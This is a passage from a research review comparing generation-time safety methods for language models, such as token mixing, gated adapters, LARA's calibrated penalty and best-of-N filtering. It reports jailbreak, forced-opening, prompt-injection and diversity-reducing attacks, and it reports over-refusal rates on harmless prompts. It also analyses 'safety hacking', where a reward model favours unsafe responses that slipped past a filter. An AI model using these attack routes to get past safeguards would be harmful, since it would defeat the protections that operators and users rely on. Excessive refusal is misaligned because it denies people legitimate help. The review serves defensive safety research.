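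An even simpler method did about as well on this model. Forcing every response to begin "I cannot comply with that request because" made the model refuse 97.7% of AdvBench prompts and 82.0% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 94.4% and 79.6% for ALIGNBEAM. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the model refused 23.7% of the time with the fixed opening, 22.3% with ALIGNBEAM and 11.0% with neither. On these figures, mixing was no better than the fixed opening at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

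Meta's safety-tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was safer than the base model with ALIGNBEAM. Judges rated 95.2% of its HarmBench responses harmless, compared with 91.6%, and 62.2% of its WildJailbreak responses, compared with 30.1%. It also avoids ALIGNBEAM's 4.6- to 6.6-fold slowdown with three candidates. Adding ALIGNBEAM to the safety-tuned version lowered its WildJailbreak score to 52.0%, so a small helper can make a safer model less safe.

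The method makes the most sense for a specialist model that has no safe version. It also worked on Llama-3.1-70B, where refusals on AdvBench rose from 16.4% to 87.3%, but refusals on OR-Bench-Hard also rose, from 8.2% to 30.2%. The mathematics specialist's accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 77.0% to 76.6%, but that test used a single candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the helper, so it doesn't measure how much the full safety setting would reduce accuracy.

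A smaller helper can also be worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Base refused 62.8% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts with a 0.5-billion-parameter helper and 41.1% with a 7-billion-parameter helper.

### Intervening only when risk appears

Mixing at every token can spoil responses that were already safe. Shen and colleagues instead mix only when the two models keep disagreeing. They call their gate a single neuron, but it is a short formula outside the language model and needs no training. At each token, it takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the models' probabilities, which is 0.80 for the bank-robbery example. It adds this gap to a running total that decays over time:

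new total = (1 − decay) × old total + gap

When the total reaches a threshold, the system mixes the probabilities for that token and resets the total. With a decay of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, a gap of 0.8 followed by one of 0.7 gives a total of 1.1 and triggers mixing. If the second gap is 0.1 instead, the total is 0.5 and the system does not mix the probabilities. Before generation starts, the large model rates the request for several kinds of risk, and the system sets α to 0.9 for a high-risk request and 0.1 for any other.

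With the same small models as in the SSD rerun, 10-token forced openings on Vicuna succeeded 5% of the time against the gated method, compared with 26% against SSD. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two methods were about equally safe, but the gated method's mathematics accuracy (78.8%) and XSTest error rate (21.8%) were much closer to the unprotected model's than SSD's were.

Qwen3-8B was already fairly safe, and even with gating, its useful responses to harmless but suspicious-looking prompts fell from 60.0% to 45.1%, while the success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 26% to 8%. The method requires fine-tuning the smallest model in each family, which developers can then reuse for the larger ones.

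*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) switches an adapter, a small set of extra safety weights, on and off instead of doing so with a second model's probabilities. It protects models that read images as well as text. Before each token, a simple classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate the risk that the response is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the system switches on the adapter for the next eight tokens. The count restarts whenever the estimate exceeds 0.8 again. The correction starts one token late because the model has already computed the current token's probabilities when the classifier detects the risk.

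The classifier is trained to recognise the point just before a response turns unsafe, and the adapter is trained to continue from there with a phrase such as "I should stop here" and a safe answer. SafeRI is therefore a form of safety fine-tuning that is applied only when needed. The table gives average scores for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Method | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.56 | 67.85 |
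| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 |
| Same adapter, always on | 89.41 | 60.44 |
| DPO | 88.85 | 44.95 |

Gating preserved nearly all of the model's general ability and most of the adapter's safety gain. The gain is small and may be partly due to chance. Keeping the adapter on for 12 tokens instead of eight after each alarm lowered the safety score to 86.54, even though leaving it on permanently gave the highest score.

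### Reweighting in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with masked or random tokens and fills in or revises positions throughout the text over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. At each step it predicts probabilities for every position at once, so a safety method can use a rough draft of the whole response.

Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, extend a method called the Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD). SAD compares the draft with 500 to 1,000 unsafe reference texts and estimates which token an unsafe text would have at each position. It then moves the model's prediction away from that token:

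new prediction = P(model) + s × (P(model) − P(unsafe))

The strength s grows as the draft becomes more similar to the reference texts. This correction reverses the direction of the mixing formula. It resembles SafeInfer's subtraction but uses reference texts instead of a harmful model. The extended version, SADDER, corrects only the positions where the model's internal activity is closer to that of an average harmful response than to that of an average safe one. Neither method trains any weights, but SADDER also needs examples of harmful and safe responses to the same prompts.

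Yusuf and colleagues tested both on LLaDA-8B-Base, using Llama Guard as the judge. On one set of prompts likely to lead to toxic text, the share of unsafe continuations fell from 38.6% to 32.4% with SAD and 29.4% with SADDER. On a second set, SAD did better than SADDER, at 27.1% compared with 29.9%. Best-of-8 sampling reduced the rate to about 19% on both sets but took eight times as much computation. On the first set, best-of-8 sampling also kept the text as fluent as before, while SADDER doubled perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another language model.

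SADDER gave little protection against DIJA, an attack that exploits the way diffusion models fill in gaps. On Dream-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate fell from 82.0% to 77.7% according to one judge, but the share of responses that Llama Guard classified as unsafe rose slightly, from 80.7% to 81.7%.

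## LARA: fine-tuning and generation-time methods tested side by side

Comparing results across papers can't show whether fine-tuning or generation-time control makes a model safer, because the papers use different models, prompts and judges. In July 2026, Chittepu and colleagues tested both approaches with the same starting models and preference data. Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing among 20 complete responses with a calibrated score came close to SafeDPO, and reweighting single tokens did worse. The tests used 3-billion-parameter models and included no attacks, and calibration made a difference according to one kind of judge but not the other.

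### One price for harm

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) supplies a score, reward − λ × cost, that any reward-guided method can use to generate text. LARA doesn't generate text itself. It sets λ once, before generation begins, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts λ throughout training.

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door without a key. One response explains how to pick the lock (reward 5, cost 3). Another recommends a locksmith and says what proof of residence to bring (reward 3, cost −1). A third is a bare refusal (reward −1, cost −4). With these invented numbers, the scores are:

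| λ | Lock-picking | Locksmith | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The first two responses tie at λ = 0.5, the gap in reward (2) divided by the gap in cost (4). Between 0.5 and 1.33 the locksmith response scores highest, and above 1.33 the refusal does. Chittepu and colleagues used 0.6 and 2.0 for Llama. They calibrated the first value and deliberately set the second too high.

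### Finding the price

The developer chooses a limit τ on average cost, and LARA looks for the lowest λ that meets it:

1. Draw 20 responses from the starting model to each of 2,000 prompts, and score them all for reward and cost.
2. Try a λ in the middle of the search range.
3. Weight each response by exp((reward − λ × cost) ÷ β) and compute the weighted average cost.
4. If the average is above τ, search the upper half of the range next. Otherwise search the lower half. Repeat until the range is very narrow.

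This binary search works because raising λ never raises the average cost, and it is fast because it reuses the same 40,000 responses for every trial value. Chittepu and colleagues repeated it on 10,000 random resamples of the data in about two minutes, then used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values. This sets λ a little above the best estimate, in case prompts in real use differ from the calibration prompts.

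They also tried a range of limits for Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20 sampling:

| Limit τ | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

Every feasible limit was met. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies λ by ten but lowers the average cost by only 0.14. A limit of −5 is infeasible, presumably because selection can't do better than the least harmful of the 20 samples.

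The limits are hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama, whose starting model already had a low average cost, and 0.8 for Qwen, which needed a looser limit. They say the cost models learned only from rankings of responses, so their zero point is arbitrary. A developer therefore couldn't take a limit from a written safety policy and would first have to look at the scores of actual responses.

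LARA also includes a theorem on how close the estimated λ is to the ideal one, but it is of little use for a calibration of this size. If reward and cost both lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search covers λ from 0 to 1, the theorem's conditions require more than nine million responses per prompt. The measured costs in the table are much better evidence that 20 responses are enough.

### Why the limit applies to averages and to complete responses

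The same λ applies to all prompts. Suppose that on a second question the harmful response has a reward of 8 and a cost of 3, and the safe one again has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.6, the harmful response scores 6.2 and the safe one 3.6. If the system picks the locksmith response for the first question and the harmful response for the second, the average cost is 1, which meets a limit of 1. InferenceGuard's budget instead applies to each response separately.

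The calibration also assumes that the system chooses among complete responses. The search measures the average cost of complete responses after reweighting, and best-of-N picks from the same kind of sample with the same score. But best-of-N only approximates the ideal solution, because it always takes the top response, while the ideal solution gives each response a probability in proportion to its weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes a closer "soft" version that draws from the N responses at random, with better-scoring ones more likely. Chittepu and colleagues advise setting N to at least the number of samples used in the calibration, because with fewer the calibrated λ would be too aggressive.

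ARGS, PARGS and Controlled Decoding only approximate the exact rule for choosing a token, so their responses come from a different distribution than the exact rule's. Their average cost at a given λ could be above or below the limit, and the calibration doesn't measure it. Chittepu and colleagues therefore call λ a heuristic for these methods, and point out that LARA adds no approximation beyond those the methods already make. A developer could measure the cost directly by running the token-level method at several values of λ, but would have to generate new text for each one.

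### How they set up the comparison

Chittepu and colleagues first fine-tuned the two starting models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on the Alpaca instruction data. They then trained a Safe RLHF version and a SafeDPO version of each. For the generation-time methods, they kept the starting model frozen and trained the scoring models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate rankings of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

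Each generation-time method ran at three penalty levels: zero, the calibrated value (0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen) and a higher value (2.0 for Llama and 3.0 for Qwen). Best-of-N used 20 samples. The token-level methods used the 50 most likely tokens at each step, with a strength w of 2.

The test prompts came from BeaverTails too. The Qwen test used 256 prompts, but versions of the paper differ on whether the Llama test used 256 or 1,024. One judge was a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, a reward model and a cost model, published by the group behind Safe RLHF. The other was GPT-4o-mini, which rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10.

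### Safe RLHF came first

The results for Llama were:

| Method | Reward and cost models as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Best trade-off | Best trade-off |
| SafeDPO | Less helpful than calibrated best-of-20, about as harmless | About equal to best-of-20 |
| Best-of-20 | Best of the generation-time methods at the calibrated λ | Almost the same at all three prices |
| Controlled Decoding | Less helpful than the starting model, most harmless of the token-level methods | Best of the token-level methods, more harmless as λ rises |
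| ARGS and PARGS | Less helpful than the starting model, but more harmless | Unhelpful, but more harmless as λ rises |

The paper plots these scores on charts but doesn't tabulate them, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. It plots the Qwen results the same way, without commentary, and leaves out PARGS there because PARGS performed much like ARGS on Llama.

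Safe RLHF's lead may come partly from being able to move further from the starting model. Choosing one of 20 samples can produce a KL divergence of at most log 20, or about 3, over a whole response. Safe RLHF penalizes divergence but sets no upper limit on it, so the model can learn to write responses that would almost never appear among 20 samples from the starting model.

The comparison may understate how well the token-level methods can perform. Chittepu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Best-of-20 can discard a response that goes wrong as a result, but a token-level method produces only one. Chittepu and colleagues also had to use their own version of Controlled Decoding, and they set the strength to 2 for all three token-level methods, although Khanov and colleagues had found that ARGS gets worse when the strength is too high. The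 fine-tuned models were at a disadvantage too, because SafeDPO was also a reimplementation and both fine-tuning methods used settings from their original papers, which had mostly tested larger models.

### Two judges, two pictures of harm

When the reward and cost models scored the responses, best-of-20 without a penalty on harm produced very harmful responses. The calibrated penalty fixed much of this, and the higher penalty reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. When GPT-4o-mini scored them, the penalty made little difference. This weakens the case for LARA, because calibrating the penalty is its whole contribution. If GPT-4o-mini's scores are accurate, plain best-of-20 with a helpfulness score would have done just as well.

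The correlations mentioned at the start, 0.73 between GPT-4o-mini's two ratings and 0.13 between the reward and cost models' scores, fit this pattern. If a judge rates overall quality twice, its ratings won't show when a system improves on one measure and gets worse on the other. It would also rate garbled text low on both scales, which would raise the correlation further.

But some of the 0.73 could be real, because training a model to be helpful also makes it somewhat more harmless. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone beat its supervised starting model on harmlessness 60.7% of the time. Safe RLHF, which also penalises harm using a separate cost model, won 76.5% of the time in the same test.

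The low correlation also doesn't prove that the cost model measures harm well. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested Safe RLHF's cost model on responses to XSTest. Human reviewers judged that the responses handled 221 of the 250 harmless questions and 179 of the 200 harmful ones correctly. The cost model rated only 18 and 14 of those responses, respectively, as acceptable. In another test, it classified 94 of 1,000 responses as safe, although human experts had confirmed that at least 714 were. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes these errors to the cost model's sensitivity to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", which often appear in refusals.

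These tests come from the developers of a competing cost model, and Chittepu and colleagues used a different model from the same family. They also compared average scores without applying a cutoff, so a cost model that is uniformly too strict would still rank the methods correctly. A cost model that reacts to keywords might not, because it would penalise a response that explains why something is dangerous and reward bland or broken text that avoids those keywords. That could be one reason this judge scored the token-level methods as so harmless and so unhelpful. Human ratings of even a few hundred responses would help decide between the judges, but the paper has none.

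Both judges ranked Safe RLHF first, so their disagreement doesn't affect that result. It matters much more for deciding whether calibrated best-of-20 improves on the uncalibrated version and how far behind Controlled Decoding is.

### Small models and direct questions

The BeaverTails questions are sensitive or harmful but contain no attack strings or forced openings, and Chittepu and colleagues did not test the methods with either. The ranking could change under attack, because a forced opening removes much of the benefit of safety fine-tuning. Best-of-20 could still use its cost model to reject harmful responses, as long as at least one of the 20 was safe.

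Some evidence suggests that Safe RLHF has trouble with harder prompts. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 98 of a Safe RLHF model's 120 responses to what the paper calls jailbreak prompts were unsafe, according to the paper's own cost model. The paper uses the term loosely, since one published example only asks the model to describe how to launder money through a business.

The starting models also differ from the ones companies deploy. They had been trained on the Alpaca data to follow instructions but had no safety training, so both approaches had a lot of harm to remove. A current chat model already refuses most direct requests for harmful content, so it would be more useful to know what a generation-time method adds to its fine-tuning. Chittepu and colleagues repeated the calibration on Llama-3.1-8B, where the calibrated λ again met the limit, but not the comparison with fine-tuning.

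### A token-level method that kept up with fine-tuning

In *GenARM* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Xu, Sehwag and colleagues got a more favourable result for token-level guidance. They started from a LLaMA-7B model with supervised fine-tuning and used the Helpful and Harmless preference data to train both a DPO version and a guide for the frozen model. With GPT-4 as judge, the guided model did about as well as the DPO version, while earlier generation-time methods did worse than the DPO version.

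The guide is itself a language model. Its score for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens, and training raises this sum for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Every token therefore has a score of its own, and the system combines the two models as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × (guide's probability)^(1/β)

In the bank-robbery example, "To", "Robbing" and "I" start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the guide gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and β is 1, their new probabilities are 0.26, 0.52 and 0.22. Generating each token takes one pass through each model, with no trial continuations.

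Xu and colleagues prove that a guide of this form can represent any ranking of complete responses that an ordinary reward model can. The method is still an approximation at the level of individual tokens, but its scores come from training on individual tokens, which probably explains much of its lead over ARGS. Chittepu and colleagues didn't include GenARM in their comparison. The GenARM result is about overall preference, and a method can match DPO on that without matching it on harmlessness.

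### Rejecting tokens below a threshold

The starting models may also partly explain why token-level methods did poorly in the LARA tests. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) used chat models that already had safety training, including Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave ARGS, Controlled Decoding and their own method the same value function, which predicts how likely the finished response is to be safe. This removes one of the main differences between methods in other comparisons.

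Their method replaces reweighting with a cutoff. The system draws a token from the language model and accepts it if the predicted probability of a safe response is at least c. Otherwise it draws another, and if a whole batch fails, it takes the best token in the batch. If the predictions in the bank-robbery example were 0.1 for "To", 0.8 for "Robbing" and 1.0 for "I", a cutoff of 0.5 would remove "To" and leave "Robbing" and "I" with sampling probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, in their original proportions. An exponential rule would also have shifted probability from "Robbing" to "I", although both pass the cutoff.

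The filter is meant to leave alone any response that would have been safe without it. With a perfect value function, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most c ÷ (1 − c) times the average of (1 − p) ÷ p, where c is the cutoff and p is the model's chance of answering a prompt safely. For a model with p = 0.9 on every prompt and a cutoff of 0.3, the bound is about 5%. At p = 0.5 it is 43%, so the bound is useful mainly for models that are already fairly safe. Real value functions make errors, so Einbinder and colleagues set the cutoff using a separate collection of safe responses.

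One of their tests gives harmlessness rates on three datasets:

| Dataset | No intervention | Controlled Decoding | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The test ran Controlled Decoding at the weakest of the five strengths tried elsewhere, which makes the filter look better. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had also supplied the labels for training the value function. In the wider comparison, the filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods or somewhat better. Its clearest advantage was that its responses stayed closer to the original model's.

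These tests didn't include a newly fine-tuned model, so they don't establish which approach is better. They do show that token-level methods made safety-trained models even safer.

### Two comparisons on fine-tuned models

*EnchTable* (2025) adjusts a model's weights to restore safety lost in later fine-tuning. On a coding task, it compares this with two methods that don't change the weights. SafeDecoding reduced the average rate of unsafe responses to 49.7%, with a utility score of 0.531. A fixed safety reminder in the prompt reduced it to 27.7%, but utility was only 0.433. *EnchTable* attributes the losses to a lack of fine control over the model's behaviour, and suggests combining such methods with changes to the weights.

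*Certifiable Safe RLHF* combined fine-tuning with a generation-time method. For each prompt, it drew ten responses from each of two fine-tuned models and selected one per model, penalizing cost above a limit. A human expert reviewed the selected responses to 80 prompts and judged 49 (61%) safe for the Safe RLHF model and 76 (95%) safe for the paper's own model. In a separate test with one response per prompt, human reviewers judged 64.0% and 93.6% safe, respectively. The two tests used different prompts, so small differences between them aren't meaningful, but choosing from ten responses didn't come close to making up for the weaker fine-tuning.

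## Does more computation at generation time make outputs safer?

Extra computation can make outputs safer or less safe, depending on how a system uses it. When a system samples more responses and returns the highest-scoring one, there are more chances for the safety model to miss a harmful response. In a 2026 test, going from 1 sample to 256 raised the share of unsafe responses from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model and lowered it to 6.8% with another. Longer reasoning before the answer has made models more robust to several kinds of attack but has helped little against plain harmful requests.

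### How a filter's few mistakes can win

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a common pipeline:

1. Draw N responses to a prompt.
2. Discard those that a safety model rates as unsafe.
3. Return the remaining response with the highest reward, or nothing if none remain.

Safety hacking occurs when the returned response passes the safety model but is unsafe. The safety model mistakenly passes a few unsafe responses, and the reward model then ranks everything that passed. If the reward model tends to score the unsafe responses too highly, they are returned far more often than their small number would suggest.

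Suppose that 1% of samples are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe response. The system returns an unsafe response whenever it draws at least one of them. The probability of this happening in N samples is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for 100 samples and over 99% for 500.

Unsafe responses don't have to beat every safe one for this to happen. For any reward threshold, Wachi and colleagues prove that

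chance of returning an unsafe response ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N

where a is the chance that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above the threshold, and u is the same chance for an unsafe sample. The right-hand side is the probability that at least one unsafe sample clears the threshold and no safe one does. If a is 0.1% and u is 1%, the system returns an unsafe response at least 57% of the time at 100 samples.

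A more accurate filter delays the problem but may not prevent it. If the unsafe responses that get through still outscore all the safe ones, cutting their number tenfold only means that it takes ten times as many samples to reach the same failure rate. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will perform in a large search, where it matters more whether the highest-scoring responses that get through are safe.

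Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which 39% of samples are safe, 1% are unsafe but pass the filter, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The unsafe samples that pass have a lower true reward than the safe ones (0.2 against 0.8), but the reward model's errors are five times as large for them. The unsafe share of returned responses rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. When the errors were equally large for both groups, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 samples.

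Stronger selection can also reduce quality when there is no safety filter. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking at generation time as the point beyond which stronger selection keeps raising the learned score while true quality falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where best-of-N accuracy first rose and then fell as N grew. These problems have definite answers, so disagreement between judges can't explain the fall. The paper's remedy uses the reinforcement learning principle of giving uncertain options a low value, and its results kept improving as N grew.

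### A test with 256 responses per prompt

To test this on a real model, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the responses, and the reward model from Safe RLHF ranked those that passed. They used a separate classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, as the ground truth for which responses were unsafe.

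The system can return an unsafe response either because no safe one passed the filter or because the unsafe one ranked above the safe ones that passed. The table shows these two causes separately and covers only the cases where the system returned a response. Some totals differ slightly from the sum because of rounding.

| Why the returned response was unsafe | 1 sample | 256 samples, Safe RLHF reward model | 256 samples, Skywork reward model |
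|---|---|---|---|
| No safe response passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| It outranked a safe response | – | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

With 256 samples, the system nearly always had a safe response to choose, so a perfect ranking would have cut the share of unsafe outputs to 1.6%. Ranking with the Safe RLHF reward model instead raised that share above its baseline, while ranking with the Skywork model achieved about a third of the possible reduction.

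The choice of reward model probably made this a hard test. The Safe RLHF model scores only helpfulness, so it may have been working as intended when it ranked a detailed harmful answer highly. Combining such a score with a safety filter relies on the filter to catch nearly every harmful answer.

With a different filter, Google's ShieldGemma 2B, the unsafe share rose less, from 12.1% at one sample to 14.8% at 256. These figures exclude prompts for which the filter rejected every candidate, which fell from 14.2% of all prompts to 1.3%. Counting those prompts too, the share that drew an unsafe response rose from about 10% to about 15%, partly because more prompts received a response.

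HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the winners it labeled unsafe may be harmless. An imperfect second judge is still better than none. InferenceGuard's tests had no second judge, so its safety rates would count every case of safety hacking as a success.

### Limiting how far the ranking can go

The remedy that Wachi and colleagues propose is to stop always taking the top-ranked response. Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, clips extreme rewards and then draws at random from the responses that passed the filter:

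probability of a response ∝ max(0, reward − λ)

Here λ is a cutoff the system calculates for each prompt, and the setting β controls how strongly the method favours high rewards. With β = 1 and four responses scoring 0, 1, 2 and 3, the cutoff is 0.67. The method returns the best response 58% of the time, the second-best 33% and the third-best 8%. Best-of-N would always return the best response.

No response's probability can be more than 1 + R ÷ β times its equal share, where R is the range of the clipped rewards. In the simulation, R was 4 and β was 1, so the limit was 5 times. About 2.5% of the responses that passed the filter were unsafe, so the method could return an unsafe one at most 12.5% of the time, however many samples it drew. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. With β at 0.02, which makes the method behave much more like best-of-N, the unsafe rate rose to 15.2% at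 8,192 samples.

The method can't remove unsafe responses that the filter wrongly passed, because it can't identify them. At its most cautious, it picks at random from everything that passed, so the unsafe share equals the filter's error rate. It can also discard a useful ranking. With the Skywork reward model and 256 samples, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top-ranked response.

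In other designs, errors enter at different points. LARA uses a calibrated penalty on harm instead of a hard cutoff, but a response still gets too high a combined score if the cost model underestimates its harm. Einbinder and colleagues' token filter keeps the language model's relative probabilities among the tokens that pass, so it adds no second ranking that could favour tokens the filter passed by mistake.

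The theory requires independent samples, so it does not cover beam search or tree search. Wachi and colleagues suggest that step-by-step searches may amplify a filter's errors even more because these searches repeatedly steer towards high scores, but they give no evidence. Saffron-1 became safer as its search grew wider, though it ranked text by a safety score alone, with no separate reward that could favour harmful answers.

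### When the candidates are too alike

Drawing more responses helps only if they differ. The earlier 3% chance that all sixteen draws are harmful assumed that each draw independently had an 80% chance of harm. If the model instead answers 80% of prompts harmfully every time and the rest safely every time, sixteen draws fail on 80% of prompts, the same as one draw.

Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, tested what happens when an attacker makes the candidates more alike. They optimised prompts to push four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters towards harmful answers while reducing the variety of the candidates. They measured variety by entropy, which is low when the same few tokens keep recurring. Successful attacks reduced entropy by only 2% to 5% on average, and the correlation between entropy and attack success ranged from −0.61 to −0.84.

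These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear that reduced diversity causes harm. The attack made responses more harmful and more alike in the same run, so the two would be correlated even if similarity caused no harm. A comparison with AutoDAN, an older attack that uses a similar search but ignores diversity, is more informative. With best-of-8, the new attack succeeded 46.5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 92.6% on Gemma3-27B, compared with 36.8% and 74.9% for AutoDAN. On the other two models, both attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time. Reducing diversity probably helps an attacker, but much of the harm doesn't depend on it.

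Sampling more candidates did not protect the models from the attack. Increasing the number from 2 to 16 left the attack's success rate almost unchanged on two models and raised it from 35.7% to 47.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers reran the attack for each number of candidates, so it could adapt to the larger pool. This is a harder test than reusing old attack prompts, as researchers did when testing RAIN.

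A better scorer helped somewhat. Replacing the general reward model with either of two that focus more on safety cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 46.5% to 27.0% or 30.1%. The rate stayed above 97% on Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, perhaps because those models produced almost no safe candidates for the scorer to pick. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar lesson from reasoning tasks, where extra computation works best with varied candidates and a reliable way to evaluate them, and may otherwise multiply errors.

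### Reasoning is a different use of computation

Best-of-N only selects among responses. As N grows, the selected response tends to have a higher score, and overrated responses are more common among those with high scores. A reasoning model uses extra computation to write a chain of thought that its answer depends on, so longer reasoning can change which answers are likely. It also doesn't choose between scored candidates, so it can't select a response because a scorer overrated it.

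However, reasoning adds no outside check. If the model misinterprets a request or hasn't learned the rule that applies, it may just generate more text based on the same mistake.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different levels of reasoning effort, with no extra safety training. In the simplest tests, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a passage that the model was supposed to ignore, in which the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, for example, or add 1 to the correct result. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate of the attacks usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page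 that the model had to read.

Forty human attackers also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules, without knowing which of five effort levels they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. When the researchers tried the successful prompts on the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest. Each level contributed only 20 successful prompts, so the overall trend is more reliable than the differences between neighbouring levels.

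### Where longer reasoning did not help

The clearest exception in OpenAI's tests was an AI attacker that could rephrase harmful requests, which usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of computation tested. It often removed the stated bad intent and asked for general information on the same subject, which the model's rules might allow. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes more to a mismatch between the grader and the rules than to a lack of robustness. That distinction may not matter much to a user who worries about what information the model reveals.

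They list four things a model needs to respond safely under attack. It must be able to tell instructions from data, the safety rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. Longer reasoning helps with the last.

Attackers can also target the reasoning. One prompt got the models to reason less, which made o1-mini much easier to attack and o1-preview somewhat easier. More reasoning helped on average. However, at every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of attempts with the longest reasoning than on typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

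Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They directly controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a set number of tokens or adding the word "Wait" to keep it going. When the limit rose from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Its success rate at protecting a secret contained in the prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for plainly harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed around 70%.

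This difference makes sense because the prompt in the first two tests specified exactly what to ignore or protect, and longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to notice and apply that rule. A harmful request usually comes with no such rule, and longer reasoning won't settle which requests the model should refuse.

Newer results on direct requests are no more encouraging. Ri and colleagues found that models usually settle on refusing or complying early in their reasoning, and that forcing them to continue reasoning past their natural stopping point didn't change this. Only 15% to 34% of the chains of thought switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the answer.

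Adding a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning had a larger effect, but mostly by making the models more cautious in general. Olmo-3-7B-Think complied with 30.7% of harmful prompts, down from 70.6%, but refused 49.1% of harmless ones, up from 21.2%. Qwen3-8B complied with 68.2% of harmful prompts, down from 86.9%, and refused 13.5% of harmless ones, up from 6.0%.

### When the model has to work out that a request is harmful

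Reasoning seems to matter more when the harm isn't obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tests models on requests whose harmful purpose emerges only when the model combines several pieces of information, often from a long document. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning and raised the rate of safe responses by about 16 percentage points.

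The chains of thought of a smaller version, GPT-oss-20b, suggest why. The model combined the pieces but failed to recognise the result as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. About a fifth of GPT-oss-120b's responses were still unsafe at high effort, even by a lenient measure that counted a response as unsafe only if the judge gave it the maximum harm score.

The content of the reasoning may matter as well as its length. *RAPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B spent a larger share of its reasoning on safety when it refused a harmful prompt than when an attack succeeded. Thinking about safety may lead the model to refuse. But the findings of Ri and colleagues suggest that a model already likely to refuse may write more about safety.

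### Visible reasoning and tool calls

These gains all concern the final answer. If users can read the chain of thought, every extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear in it. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful token is then about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. For L tokens, each with probability p of being harmful, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^L, the same formula as for drawing an unsafe sample.

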